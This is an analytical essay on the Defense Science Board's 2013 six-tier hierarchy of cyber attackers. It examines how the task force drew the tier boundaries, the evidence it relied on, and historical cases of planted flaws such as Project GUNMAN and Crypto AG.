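# The Defense Science Board's six-tier cyber threat hierarchy of 2013

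## Who wrote the 2013 report, and what were they asked to do?

The six-tier cyber threat hierarchy ranks computer attackers by their capabilities. It comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), which studied whether American weapons and military networks would keep working under attack. The Pentagon had asked for a way to measure how well its systems would withstand an attack, and the board developed the ranking while trying to provide one. Attackers in the two lowest tiers (I and II) use flaws that are already public, those in the middle two (III and IV) discover new ones, and those in the top two (V and VI) insert flaws into the products their targets use. Later frameworks for rating attackers cite the hierarchy.

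### The Board and its authority

The Defense Science Board was a committee of scientists, engineers, executives and retired officers who gave the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. It grew out of a proposal in the 1950s by the Hoover Commission, a review of how the federal government was organised, for a standing committee of leading scientists to look out for discoveries that could lead to new weapons. The Board first met on 20 September 1956 and originally had 25 members, according to its *History of the DSB*. When the Pentagon referred a question to the Board, some Board members and other experts formed a temporary task force, which delivered briefings and a written report with a suggested plan for carrying out its recommendations.

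Nobody in the Pentagon had to follow the 2013 report. The Defense Science Board is a federal advisory committee, and under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the function of such a committee is "advisory only" and the responsible official or agency makes the decisions. The report's title page carries a disclaimer that the conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position. Paul Kaminski, then the Board's chairman, endorsed all the recommendations in a covering letter of 11 October 2012, but he had no power to order anyone to carry them out. The hierarchy therefore began as the opinion of an expert panel, and this report alone does not justify calling it the Pentagon's own threat model.

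The Board no longer exists as a separate body. On 29 January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced that Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved merging the Board with a newer panel, the Defense Innovation Board. According to the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the department would set up the combined board before terminating the two old ones. The successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, has a charter filed on 25 February 2026. Its advice is not binding either, since officials "may act upon" it.

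### The assignment

William J. Lynn, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, commissioned the study on 19 May 2011. The Defense Science Board task force summarized his request as two tasks (page 16): to define, if possible, meaningful measures of how resilient the military's operational systems are to cyber attack, and to identify strategies and techniques that could make them more resilient. The task force defined resilience as the ability to keep operating acceptably despite a disruption (page 2). A hospital whose generator starts up during a power cut is resilient in this sense.

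Lynn asked for more in his full memo, on pages 96 to 98. He wanted the group to work out how various attacks would unfold, apply what it learned to two or three military missions, survey how people in fields such as insurance and finance measure resilience, and estimate what further research would cost. He did not ask for a classification of attackers, but he hinted at one when he wrote that the department had to understand how to measure resilience "relative to various cyber attacks and adversaries". A system that withstands an amateur hacker may fail against a foreign intelligence service, so a statement about resilience means little unless we know who is attacking.

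Lynn acknowledged in the memo that earlier efforts to develop useful metrics had "largely failed" and that there was no guarantee this one would do better. If the task force fell short, it was to explain the weaknesses of the metrics it proposed and describe a process for improving them over time.

The request came amid concern about cyberattacks. In a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Lynn had disclosed that an infected flash drive had compromised classified military networks in 2008, and in the 2011 memo Lynn ranked this as the most significant breach of US systems to date. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, had wrecked uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran and made it widely known that code could destroy machinery as well as steal data. Intruders were also taking weapon designs from the department and its contractors. The task force wrote on page 3 of "staggering losses",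 and it thought the blueprints were perhaps the lesser part of the damage. The thieves had also learned how American forces use their equipment, such as which processes run automatically and which need a person, and that knowledge could save an adversary years in developing countermeasures. The Board had long warned of such threats, and page 19 lists eleven of its earlier publications on the subject, the oldest from 1994.

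### The people and the method

James Gosler of Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and Lewis Von Thaer of General Dynamics, a large defence contractor, co-chaired the task force. The appendix on page 99 lists nineteen other members. Some came from companies (Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Google, IBM), and others from Cornell University, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and research organisations that work for the government, such as MITRE. Seven, including two retired admirals, appear as independent consultants. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied advisers. The covering letter gives a total of 24 members, which must include some of the advisers.

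The task force was well informed, but it also had a stake in the subject. Several members worked for companies that sell the department its weapons and networks, and the group recommended a programme whose most expensive part it estimated at more than $500 million a year. This is a reason to treat its account of how bad things were with some care, though it is harder to see how such an interest would have biased the ranking of attackers.

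Much of the 18-month study was spent on briefings, more than 50 of them, from military and intelligence officials, companies, universities, national laboratories and policymakers. The list of briefings on pages 101 to 103 starts in March 2011, two months before Lynn signed the memo. That first meeting was mostly about measurement. AT&T, the State Department, researchers from Columbia and Duke, and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, gave talks on metrics or measures, and Carl Landwehr of the National Science Foundation gave one titled "Why This is So Hard?". The last meeting listed, in February 2012, covered deterrence and conventional forces.

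The six-tier hierarchy rests on the judgement of experienced people who had heard a great deal of testimony. The public text contains no experiment by the task force and no data set of attacks from which the tiers could be derived.

### Publication and what stayed secret

The task force stopped gathering information in August 2012, the covering letters followed in October, and the report is dated January 2013. It became public in early March. Rosenzweig (2013), in *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats*, a 7 March post on the national-security law site Lawfare, welcomed it as a change from analysis that was too often "episodic and anecdotal". Rosenzweig, a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that most readers would focus on the conclusion that the United States could not be confident its critical systems would work under attack from a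 sophisticated opponent.

Press coverage put little emphasis on the six tiers. Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* opens with the military's unreadiness and reaches the tiers only well down the page. The Benton Institute's *Pentagon cyberdefenses weak, report warns*, a short digest, concentrates on offensive weapons, intelligence and the nuclear deterrent and doesn't mention the tiers. Rosenzweig was more prescient and picked out the new method of ranking attackers as one of the items of longer-term interest.

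Both news items correctly refer to an "unclassified version". On page 19, the Defense Science Board task force explained that it had prepared versions at different levels of classification because facts and background data about cyber attacks are sensitive. The Board also met in private, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The public text may therefore leave out evidence, which matters most for statements about what foreign intelligence services can do. When the text gives little support for such a statement, an outsider cannot tell whether it rests on secret evidence or on very little evidence.

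### The basic terms

The hierarchy depends on a few common security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want, like a back door whose latch doesn't quite catch. An exploit is a way of taking advantage of the flaw, such as pushing a plastic card past the latch. In computing, an exploit is often a program, so people can copy and sell it. The Defense Science Board task force noted on page 18 of its report that attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000 on web forums and the black market, and that almost anyone could use them to attack a known flaw that the owner had not fixed.

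A patch corrects a software flaw, as when a phone installs an update overnight. It helps only the people who install it, and a maker can write one only for a flaw it knows about. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker and the defenders have not yet discovered, so they have had zero days to fix it. Similarly, if a burglar knows that hitting a popular padlock in a particular spot opens it, every owner of that padlock is exposed while the manufacturer remains unaware of the flaw.

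Malicious code is software meant to do harm, such as a fake invoice in an email that starts recording passwords when the victim opens it. It can also be in a product before the customer opens the box, which is why the supply chain, the series of firms and places a product passes through on its way to the user, matters. An ordinary laptop may contain chips from one country and software from another and be assembled in a third, and someone could tamper with it at any stage.

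A red team is a friendly group that attacks a system to test it. The Pentagon's red teams had been beating its defences with tools from the internet, which was one of the facts that alarmed the task force.

### Why a request for metrics produced a ranking

The Defense Science Board task force spent several months looking in business, universities and government for a metric that could directly determine or predict how secure or resilient a given system is, and reported on page 34 that it had found none. One reason it gave is that small changes can have disproportionate effects. Altering a few critical bits in a weapon's fire-control system may make the weapon useless, while altering millions of bits in less important software may hardly matter, so a count of defects or changes is a poor measure of the danger. It is also hard to know whether an intruder is already inside, and investigators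 often find that a successful intrusion went unnoticed for a year or more.

The task force also stated a logical difficulty on page 31. Although many tests can show that a system is weak, none can prove that it is secure. A red team that fails to get in has shown only that it did not find a way with the time and tools it had.

The task force proposed recording how many networks had been audited and with what results, and how long staff took to patch a system or notice an intruder. It estimated that the department would need about two years of this data before it could begin to compare network designs. These figures measure how diligently an organisation maintains its systems. The task force acknowledged that this is different from resilience, but expected the measures to improve resilience indirectly.

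The task force had to write a strategy without a standard for measuring the systems the strategy was supposed to protect. It also had to discuss in the same document both amateurs with downloaded tools and governments with billions to spend. On page 2 it introduced the hierarchy under the heading of terminology, explaining that any detailed discussion of the threat and the possible responses needed "some common language". On page 13 it warned that without a common language any metrics effort would probably fail, because nobody could compare results across the Defense Department.

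The task force's treatment of risk suggests that the ranking was a substitute for the missing metric, though it never wrote this. On page 29 it described risk as a function of the threat, the system's vulnerabilities and the consequences of losing the system, and it divided the threat into an adversary's intent and capability. It had no number for a system's vulnerability, but it could rank adversaries by capability and then discuss which defences were worth attempting against which adversaries. The Defense Science Board's 2016 sixtieth-anniversary booklet lists "matching our defenses to the sophistication of the threats" as the first example of the Board's work on cyber.

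## Why did the report draw the boundaries where it did?

The Defense Science Board task force never justified the five boundaries between its six tiers in one place. On page 21 it stated only the classification's purpose, which was to help people discuss which protective measures and recovery actions suited which attackers. Its reasons for the boundaries are scattered through the recommendations. Together, they make a good argument for two of the boundaries, the one between Tiers II and III and the one between Tiers IV and V. The other three have different justifications.

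### The argument from remedies

Once a software flaw is publicly known, the software's maker can write a patch, and a defender who installs it shuts out every attacker who relied on the flaw, whether they bought their tools or wrote them. The Defense Science Board task force thought that most successful attacks on Pentagon networks were preventable in this way, and it blamed them on staff mistakes and out-of-date software (p. 65).

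Patching cannot stop an attacker who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, because no patch exists. The defender also cannot reliably check for such a flaw in advance. On pages 77 and 78, the task force warned the Pentagon not to require that a system be protected against Tiers III and IV, because testers would then have to certify the system "against undiscovered vulnerabilities". The defender can still detect the intruder, cut off the infected part of the network and recover.

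Defending against planted flaws takes more than finding accidental ones. If software makers caught nearly all their own mistakes, attackers who depend on those mistakes would have few ways in, but an attacker with access to the product during manufacture could still add a new flaw and hide it from the tests. The task force complained on page 6 that much of the department's money and effort went on inherent vulnerabilities, the accidental kind, and on page 30 that the department had "barely begun" to deal with the planted kind. If the defender cannot rule out a planted flaw, it makes sense to try to persuade the few who could plant one that using it would do them more harm than good.

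So the remedy changes twice, and a three-part rule on page 6 gives the result:

- Defensive measures can stop Tiers I and II, "when properly executed".
- Fixing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV, so the department also needs measures such as consequence management, which means limiting the damage from attacks that succeed.
- Full defence against Tiers V and VI is impossible, so the strategy has to include deterrence.

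The task force used the same grouping on page 74, where it discussed the skills its technical staff would need, and on page 78, where it discussed design requirements.

The boundary between Tiers IV and V also matters for deterrence, which works only against attackers whom the victim can identify and who have something to lose. On page 7 the task force expected deterrence to remain viable only because the attackers in Tiers V and VI were a few states with "much to hold at risk", and because it was confident that the United States could identify who had launched an attack on that scale. On page 10 it said that terrorist organisations and lone wolves would not be deterred, so the department had to keep them out.

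The boundary is supposed to separate findable flaws from planted ones, and attackers who can't be deterred from those who can. These two divisions need not fall in the same place. The task force acknowledged on page 23 that a state might use non-state groups as proxies and give them high-tier capabilities, which "blurs distinctions" it had adopted. A terrorist group that could use a flaw planted by a state would be very hard to keep out and very hard to deter.

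The remedies also overlap more than the rule implies. A good backup helps whether the intruder used an old flaw or a new one. A table on pages 63 and 64 provides a rough check. In it, the task force rated nine commercial security technologies by the tiers they address. Three address only Tiers I and II, and five address Tiers I to IV. The ninth, which keeps an organisation's data in a sealed compartment on a mobile device, addresses Tiers I to III. Eight of the nine ratings therefore stop at one of the two boundaries where, according to the argument, the remedy should change. This is only modest support, because the task force also devised the tiers and did not explain its ratings.

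The task force seems to have cared more about the upper of the two boundaries. Its summary of the strategy on page 32 has one heading for deterring Tiers V and VI and another for minimising the impact of Tiers I to IV, without separating Tiers III and IV from Tiers I and II.

### The boundaries inside each class

None of this explains why there are six tiers rather than three. Tier I attackers depend on other people's malicious code, while Tier II attackers can write their own for flaws that are already public, but the same patch stops both. Tiers III and IV both find new flaws. The Defense Science Board task force wrote on page 22 that a major distinction between them is scale, with Tier IV made up of larger, well-organised teams, though the size of the team doesn't change how exposed an unpatched flaw is. The task force also used scale to separate Tiers V and VI, describing a Tier VI attacker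 on page 23 as having the "funding, people and equipment" to run many high-end operations at once.

These distinctions may still be worth making. A security program that recognises a popular attack kit by its code could miss a home-made tool that exploits the same flaw, and a large team can attack more targets and keep going for longer. The task force nearly gave such a reason for the high tiers. On page 64, it hoped to raise attackers' costs and so limit "the number of operations they can afford to attempt". An attacker with fewer resources would reach that limit sooner, so it matters to a defender whether the opponent is in Tier V or Tier VI.

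But these are differences in how much trouble an attacker can cause, and hardly any of the recommendations depend on them. The task force usually wrote "Tier V-VI" as if it were a single tier. On page 42, its first recommendation requires the nuclear forces to survive a "Tier V-VI attack", but on page 85 the same recommendation requires them to survive a "Tier VI attack". If the difference had affected what the Pentagon was supposed to build, somebody would probably have caught the discrepancy.

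A worse inconsistency appears on page 21, where the task force's descriptions of three classes of attacker don't match its own tiers. The lowest class relies on others for malicious code, the middle class can write tools for publicly known flaws "as well as discovering new vulnerabilities", and the highest can create vulnerabilities. Tier II attackers write their own tools, so these descriptions put them in the middle class, although the hierarchy puts them in the lowest.

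The version of the hierarchy on page 21 sorts attackers by skill, and writing a program takes much more skill than running someone else's. The version on page 2 sorts them by whether they use known, discovered or created vulnerabilities. Only the page 2 version fits the rule on page 6, because a patch stops attackers who write tools for known vulnerabilities but not those who discover new ones.

### The evidence for the classes

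The evidence is best for the lowest tiers. On page 18, the Defense Science Board task force cited Symantec's figures for 2011, when the security company counted nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities and more than 400 million variants of malicious code that tried to exploit them, or over 80,000 variants per vulnerability. Defenders therefore have far fewer flaws to repair than hostile programs to recognise, which is a point in favour of classifying attackers by the flaws they use. The same paragraph lists low prices for attack kits, which fit the claim that almost anyone can be a Tier I attacker, though the prices have no footnote of their own.

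The task force also reported on page 28, citing a 2011 annual report on weapons testing, that Pentagon red teams "invariably" broke into the department's networks with Tier I and II methods. Low-tier attacks were therefore enough to defeat the defences of the time, but this doesn't establish the page 6 rule that properly executed defences would stop such attacks.

For the middle and high tiers, the task force relied on briefings, and only the titles of those briefings are public. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave "Examples of Advanced Cyber Threat Assessments" and a talk on its centre for assessing threats to the supply chain. The National Security Agency (NSA) spoke about red teams. No title on pages 101 to 103 mentions a ranking of attackers.

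The task force made its most specific claim about the high tiers on page 2, where it said that their capabilities were limited to "just a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia". It attached two footnotes for China, one for Russia and none for the United States. The footnotes for China cite a 2011 report to Congress, "Foreign Spies Stealing US Economic Secrets in Cyber Space", and March 2012 Senate testimony by General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command. The footnote for Russia cites Sharon Maneki's 2009 history of Project GUNMAN, published by the NSA, which describes how Soviet agents bugged typewriters in American diplomatic buildings.

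For China, the report to Congress covers theft. Even a long record of theft is weak evidence that a country can plant flaws in products, because a spy can steal documents by exploiting a known flaw and a careless user. The task force mentioned better evidence on page 4, a 2010 conference paper by researchers in Zhengzhou that outlined how to modify hardware covertly. On page 46 it also cited a study of Chinese military writings about disabling American command networks in a war. The paper is evidence of technical interest and the writings are evidence of intent, but neither is a case of China planting a flaw.

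The classified version may have contained more about China, but the part that leaked was also about theft. *Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation*, a sceptical 2013 blog post republished by GlobalSecurity.org, discusses a *Washington Post* story based on a confidential section of the report. The story reported that Chinese hackers had compromised the designs of many advanced American weapons.

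The evidence for Russia is of the right kind, but it is old. GUNMAN did involve altered hardware, but the typewriters reached the American buildings between 1976 and 1984, and the Soviet Union, which ran the operation, no longer exists. Russia may well have inherited the skill, but the footnote cannot establish that.

The task force called the United States "a leader in cyber offensive capabilities" on page 9 without citing a source, and explained on page 49 that anyone mounting an offensive operation must "discover or create useful vulnerabilities". The claim about the United States may still be the most credible of the three, because the NSA supplied one of the task force's advisers.

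### The examples on page 23

The Defense Science Board task force illustrated the hierarchy with a handful of attacks. These attacks are a useful test of the definitions, because each should meet the definition of the tier the task force chose for it.

The report's example of Tier I is phishing, an email from an unknown sender with malicious code inside. Its example of Tier II is spear-phishing, an email made to look as if it comes from someone the victim knows. The two differ in how the attacker deceives the victim, but either email could carry the same program and exploit the same flaw. A spear-phisher can use a $40 kit, which is Tier I behaviour by definition, and a spy service can put a zero-day in the attachment.

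In a test described on pages 68 and 69, the chief information officer of a technology organisation sent about 2,000 employees a fake email in April 2011 that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and warned of a possible tax audit. Almost half clicked on the link. The test was close to a Tier II attack as described on page 23, because the email impersonated a known colleague, but it contained no malicious code. Spear-phishing adds research on the victim to ordinary phishing. That research might fit the more focused aims the task force ascribed to Tier II on page 22, but the definition of Tier II in the report's table of tiers is about writing tools.

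Flame, a spying program that became public in 2012, is an example of Tier IV. The task force reasoned that software so complex "most likely required a well-funded professional team", which matches the part of the Tier IV definition about organisation. The task force did not say whether Flame used any undiscovered vulnerability, although that is supposed to separate the middle tiers from the low ones.

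The other Tier IV example is harder to accept. The task force wrote that the "software complexity and sophistication" of Operation BUCKSHOT YANKEE were those of Tier IV. BUCKSHOT YANKEE was the Pentagon's name for its own clean-up after the flash-drive infection of 2008, so the task force presumably meant the malicious program, a worm called agent.btz. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another.)

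Published descriptions make agent.btz sound ordinary. Computerworld reported in 2010 that it was a variant of a well-known, low-risk worm and that its removal ranked as "easy". *Wired*'s article that year, "Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack", opens by describing a variant of a "relatively-benign" worm that was already three years old, according to a Forensic Focus reprint of the opening lines. In an update to the article, *Wired* asked Lynn, who had disclosed the breach, about the worm's limited capability. "It isn't the most capable threat, I agree with that," he replied, according to a Brookings reprint, but he maintained that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service.

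The way the worm spread doesn't sound like Tier IV either. The task force itself thought the likely cause was a well-meaning service member who broke the rules by moving a flash drive between unclassified and classified computers (page 69). According to the encyclopedia article *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon tried to stop the worm by banning such drives and switching off autorun, the Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. None of these accounts mentions a flaw that was unknown at the time.

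Some evidence does, at least partly, support placing agent.btz in Tier IV. John Pironti, a security consultant with military clients, told Computerworld that the variant could have been more dangerous than it looked. In 2011 Dawn reported that more potent versions were still appearing, which suggests somebody kept working on it. In 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed agent.btz to Russian intelligence services, as *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense* also notes. A patient, state-backed team would meet the organisational half of the Tier IV definition.

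The task force rated the software, not the people behind it, and by that standard the public evidence on agent.btz points to a lower tier. *Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation* calls the rating "inflated". The post is not entirely reliable, since it names Stuxnet as a Tier IV example where page 23 of the report has Flame, but it is probably right about agent.btz unless the classified version contained something quite different.

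The trouble comes partly from using attacks as examples of tiers that describe attackers. The task force warned on page 23 that capable attackers use the simplest method that will do the job, partly to hide among amateurs. An attack can therefore establish only the attacker's minimum tier. Agent.btz could be a low-tier program from a high-tier state, which the hierarchy could have accommodated if the task force had rated the worm and the state separately.

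The report gives no example of Tier III. Its examples also don't show how Tier V differs from Tier VI, because the text on page 23 introduces the GUNMAN typewriters as "Tier V-VI" and the caption on page 24 calls them Tier VI.

### Do the tiers measure one thing?

On page 2, the Defense Science Board task force described the hierarchy as a ranking of capabilities organised by two criteria, skill and resources, which often go together. The fuller definitions on pages 22 and 23 add two more.

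Motive is one of the criteria in the table, which describes Tier III attackers as stealing personal and corporate data to sell to other criminals. A political activist who works alone, finds a new flaw in a government's email system and publishes the contents would belong in Tier III under the description on page 2, for discovering a vulnerability. Under the table, the activist fits neither Tier III, because they sell nothing, nor Tier IV, which is for teams. Motive should not be part of a capability scale, since the task force itself separated intent from capability in its account of risk on page 29.

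The hierarchy also adds the kind of organisation as a criterion. Tier IV is for "criminal or state actors", and Tiers V and VI are for states only. Yet on page 4 the task force reported that criminals "routinely insert modified or replacement card readers" into cash machines to steal customers' data. These criminals are not states, but they alter hardware to create a weakness that was not there before, and creating weaknesses is the defining ability of the high tiers. A card reader is much easier to tamper with than a military chip, but if that is why these criminals don't belong in the high tiers, then the difficulty of the target matters as well as the act of creating a flaw.

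The Tier III definition also mistakenly refers to the discovery and use of "unknown malicious code", whereas page 2 refers to new vulnerabilities. The Symantec figures show that new code is common, while new vulnerabilities are relatively rare. Anyone who writes a new program to exploit an old vulnerability has produced unknown malicious code but belongs in Tier II.

The best defence of mixing these traits is that they tend to occur together. Planting a flaw in a factory abroad takes money, patience, secrecy and often spies, and governments are more likely than gangs to have all four. Limiting the high tiers to states also suits the task force's plan to deter states. Combining the traits is convenient for describing a typical opponent, but it doesn't work for an unusual one, such as a brilliant loner or a criminal group with a state's tools. Those opponents are easier to classify with the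 short definitions on page 2 than with the table.

### Earlier classifications

Researchers at Sandia, where co-chair James Gosler worked, had already built a classification that kept these traits apart. In *Categorizing Threat*, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) argued that there were now too many attackers to study each one and design defences against it. They proposed grouping attackers into a few levels by measurable attributes, and explicitly left out motivation and goals. They also wanted intelligence agencies to be able to tell a power company what level of attacker it faced without revealing a classified name.

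Their matrix has two families of attributes. Commitment covers how determined and stealthy the attacker is and how much time it will spend. Resources covers the number of technical staff, their knowledge, and the attacker's access to the target. *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, makes level 1 the highest, with hundreds of technical staff and a time span of "years to decades". The slides contrast these levels with older labels such as "Hackers" and "Organized Crime", and recommend focusing on "threat levels not adversary names". The task force's table partly returns to the older labels, since it includes criminals and states.

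Sandia also dealt with intent separately. *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007) made discovering an adversary's intent one step in the analysis and developing threat profiles another. Separate columns make it easy to describe the lone activist as having high knowledge and a staff of one.

The six tiers resemble this work but may not descend from it. Both schemes rank attackers by capability, and Duggan and colleagues also grouped their case studies into high, middle and low levels. But the Defense Science Board task force cited no Sandia publication in its footnotes and listed no briefing from Sandia, and Gosler's job there is not evidence of where the tiers came from. The Sandia matrix has no attribute for the kind of vulnerability an attacker can use, so the split into known, discovered and created flaws did not come from it.

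The matrix's origins within Sandia are documented. Duggan and colleagues described it as an extension of Duggan's earlier profiles of cyber threats, and Sandia had published Duggan's *Generic Threat Profiles* on that subject in 2005. The laboratory was still working on the problem while the task force was meeting. In the March 2012 report *Cyber Threat Metrics*, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues observed that threats are "much easier to list than to describe", and easier to describe than to measure.

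The Board's own earlier studies are another possible source of the boundaries. The list of them on page 19 includes a 2005 study of the microchip supply and a 2007 study of foreign influence on the department's software, so the Board had been examining where the department's chips and code came from for years before it ranked attackers by their ability to tamper with them. However, the task force presented the listed studies as earlier warnings and did not cite any of them as the source of the tiers.

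## What does it mean to create a vulnerability?

An attacker creates a vulnerability by altering a product so that it contains a weakness, and then waits for the target to use the product. The attacker doesn't have to find a mistake that somebody else made. The task force thought that this ability, which distinguishes Tiers V and VI from the lower tiers, took billions of dollars and years of work.

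### Accidental and planted flaws

On page 29 the Defense Science Board task force contrasted inherent vulnerabilities, which are accidental, with "operationally introduced" ones. By the second phrase it evidently meant flaws that somebody adds on purpose, rather than careless mistakes such as leaving a default password in place, because its example on page 4 is the Soviet operation that altered typewriters.

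A planted flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. A faulty password check, for example, is the same flaw whether the programmer made a mistake or added it deliberately for a foreign government. But planting a flaw gives an attacker more knowledge and control than searching for accidental flaws and using whichever ones they find. The attacker knows where the planted flaw is from the start, can put it in a product the target is likely to buy, and can sometimes design it so that nobody else can use it.

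Planted flaws are also hard to count because they can look like design errors. The Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017) warned that a well-made one would go unnoticed until the attacker activated it, and might pass for a design error even then. The report found little evidence of successful planting in American weapons, although some incidents may have been failed attempts. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether such attacks are rare or the successful ones are well hidden.

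It makes sense for created vulnerabilities to be rare. According to the 2017 group, creating one may take years, because the attacker has to study the target and its suppliers, build the altered part, get it into the product and make it work. An attacker who has stolen the design documents and finds an accidental flaw can skip most of these steps. The group thought this might well be the cheapest and safest way to attack a weapon, and exercises by all three military services had shown that it was feasible.

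### Where an attacker can plant a flaw

The definition of Tier V on page 22 covers a product's design, development, manufacture and passage through the supply chain. A design flaw ends up in every copy. At the factory, an attacker can swap a component in a single batch, and during delivery someone can open a crate, alter its contents and reseal it.

Vulnerabilities can also be created after a product is sold. An update lets the maker, or anyone who has broken into the maker's systems, change a product that customers already trust. The Defense Science Board's 2017 group gave the example of FTDI, a chip company that used a Windows driver update to disable computers containing copies of its chips. Maintenance provides another opportunity because old equipment needs spare parts.

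Ordinary commercial chips are the easiest for an attacker to tamper with, but it is hard to predict which ones will end up in a weapon. The supply chain for a new weapon is much harder to enter, but an attacker who manages it knows where the part is going.

The 2017 group considered spare parts the most attractive target for a sophisticated adversary, because they let it enter the supply chain and target particular systems. About 70 percent of the electronics in a weapon are obsolete or out of production before the weapon enters service, so the military may have to buy from resellers whose stock is hard to trace. Its public requests for repairs and replacements often reveal which part fits which system. Counterfeiters already get parts into this supply chain, and a state could presumably do so too.

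### Project GUNMAN

The task force's main example of a planted flaw is the typewriters that Soviet agents bugged between 1976 and 1984. All 16 were IBM Selectrics, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad. Maneki (2012) gives a detailed account, based on internal records and interviews, in *Learning from the Enemy*, a later version of the history that the task force cited.

A Selectric prints with a metal ball covered in raised characters. When the typist presses a key, small metal arms move in a combination unique to that character and turn the ball into position. The Soviet engineers replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic ones, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They hid sensors and circuits inside a metal support bar that looked solid. The sensors detected the magnetic disturbance as the arms moved, and the circuits converted it into a code of four bits per character. After storing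 eight characters, the device sent them in a short radio burst to a listening post nearby.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, fewer than the 26 letters of the alphabet, so some characters must have shared a code. Maneki reports that the results were ambiguous and that NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. The device also missed the hyphen and the space, since neither moved the ball. The task force therefore exaggerated slightly when it wrote on page 4 that the Soviets received "every keystroke", and its wording on page 24, "nearly every typed key", is more accurate.

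The Soviets took great care to hide the signal. The bursts were too short for the inspectors' older equipment to register, and they used the same frequency band as Soviet television. The operators could also switch the devices off remotely when inspectors came. In 1978 an American technician examined the embassy's typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and other electrical parts, assuming that a bug would need to draw power from them. Most of the devices then in the embassy ran on batteries and did not alter those parts.

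The Americans learned of the threat only because an ally found a bug in its embassy and warned them in 1983. Maneki doesn't name the ally. According to Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher machines, it was France, and the bug was in a teleprinter.

In February 1984 President Reagan approved a secret plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and send the old machines, about 11 tons of them, to the NSA. Some 25 people worked six days a week, comparing X-rays of each item with images of what it should look like. On the evening of 23 July a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning the engineers argued about whether the typewriter was bugged or was a model with built-in memory. They decided it was bugged because of the number of circuits in the metal bar. The technician received a $5,000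 bonus and said the discovery was luck.

The account on pages 23 and 24 of the 2013 report mostly matches Maneki's, but it goes too far in stating as fact that Soviet agents inserted the bugs at customs checkpoints. Maneki says only that this is the most likely explanation. The FBI couldn't reconstruct where the typewriters had been, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. The customs theory is still plausible, since NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit a device in half an hour.

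Altering hardware on its way to a customer is enough for Tier V. Tier VI attackers also combine cyber operations with a state's military and intelligence powers, and the Soviet Union arguably did this. It controlled the customs posts, had a listening post close to the embassy and seems to have known how American inspectors worked. Its reputation for hiding microphones in walls also led the Americans to look for the wrong kind of bug. GUNMAN is weaker evidence for the other mark of Tier VI, running many such operations at once. It involved only sixteen typewriters in two buildings, although the bug in the ally's embassy suggests that the Soviet effort was larger.

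### The substituted chip

The Defense Science Board task force thought a modern GUNMAN would use a computer chip. On page 25 it described an attacker who opens a chip's package and replaces the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) with an altered one. The chip would work normally until something triggered it, such as a particular input, a location or the speed of an aircraft. It might then destroy itself, give wrong results or leak information.

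The task force called this "very feasible", but its example is notional, as the caption on page 25 makes clear, and the report describes no such chip found in a weapon. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) is also hypothetical, warning that a handful of rogue transistors could "in principle" undermine a device.

A handful of transistors would be very hard to find. The task force reported that commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code and complex chips to more than 2 billion transistors (p. 26). It estimated that fully testing a single product would take years, even with the best equipment. That is probably optimistic if the product contains a hidden trigger. For example, if a chip misbehaves only when it reads one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers every second would need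 almost 600 years to test all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities.

Even faults that nobody is hiding get past testers. The task force mentioned the arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium processor, which was discovered in 1994, shortly after the chip went on sale. A planted flaw can be worse because it can be designed to pass the test. Volkswagen did this with software that ran its cars cleanly during emissions tests and let them pollute much more on the road. The Defense Science Board's 2017 group used the case to show how hard such tampering is to detect. Volkswagen itself was responsible, so inspecting the cars for signs of outside interference would not have helped.

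### Cases that came to light later

Far more planted flaws are publicly known now than in 2013. One of the largest operations, run through the Swiss company Crypto AG, had already been going for decades when the task force met. The company sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, used a classified CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, confirms that foreign intelligence services owned the firm and that it exported "weak" devices.

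The flaw was in the machines' design. They seemed to disguise each message with endless random characters, but the sequence repeated often enough for NSA computers to find the pattern. Friendly governments got secure versions. The two agencies split the scheme's profits each year. According to Miller, Crypto machines at times accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The scheme is a better example of Tier VI than GUNMAN because it combined a front company, bribery of officials and worldwide interception, and worked against many countries at once. It did not work against the Soviet Union or China, which distrusted the company and never bought from it.

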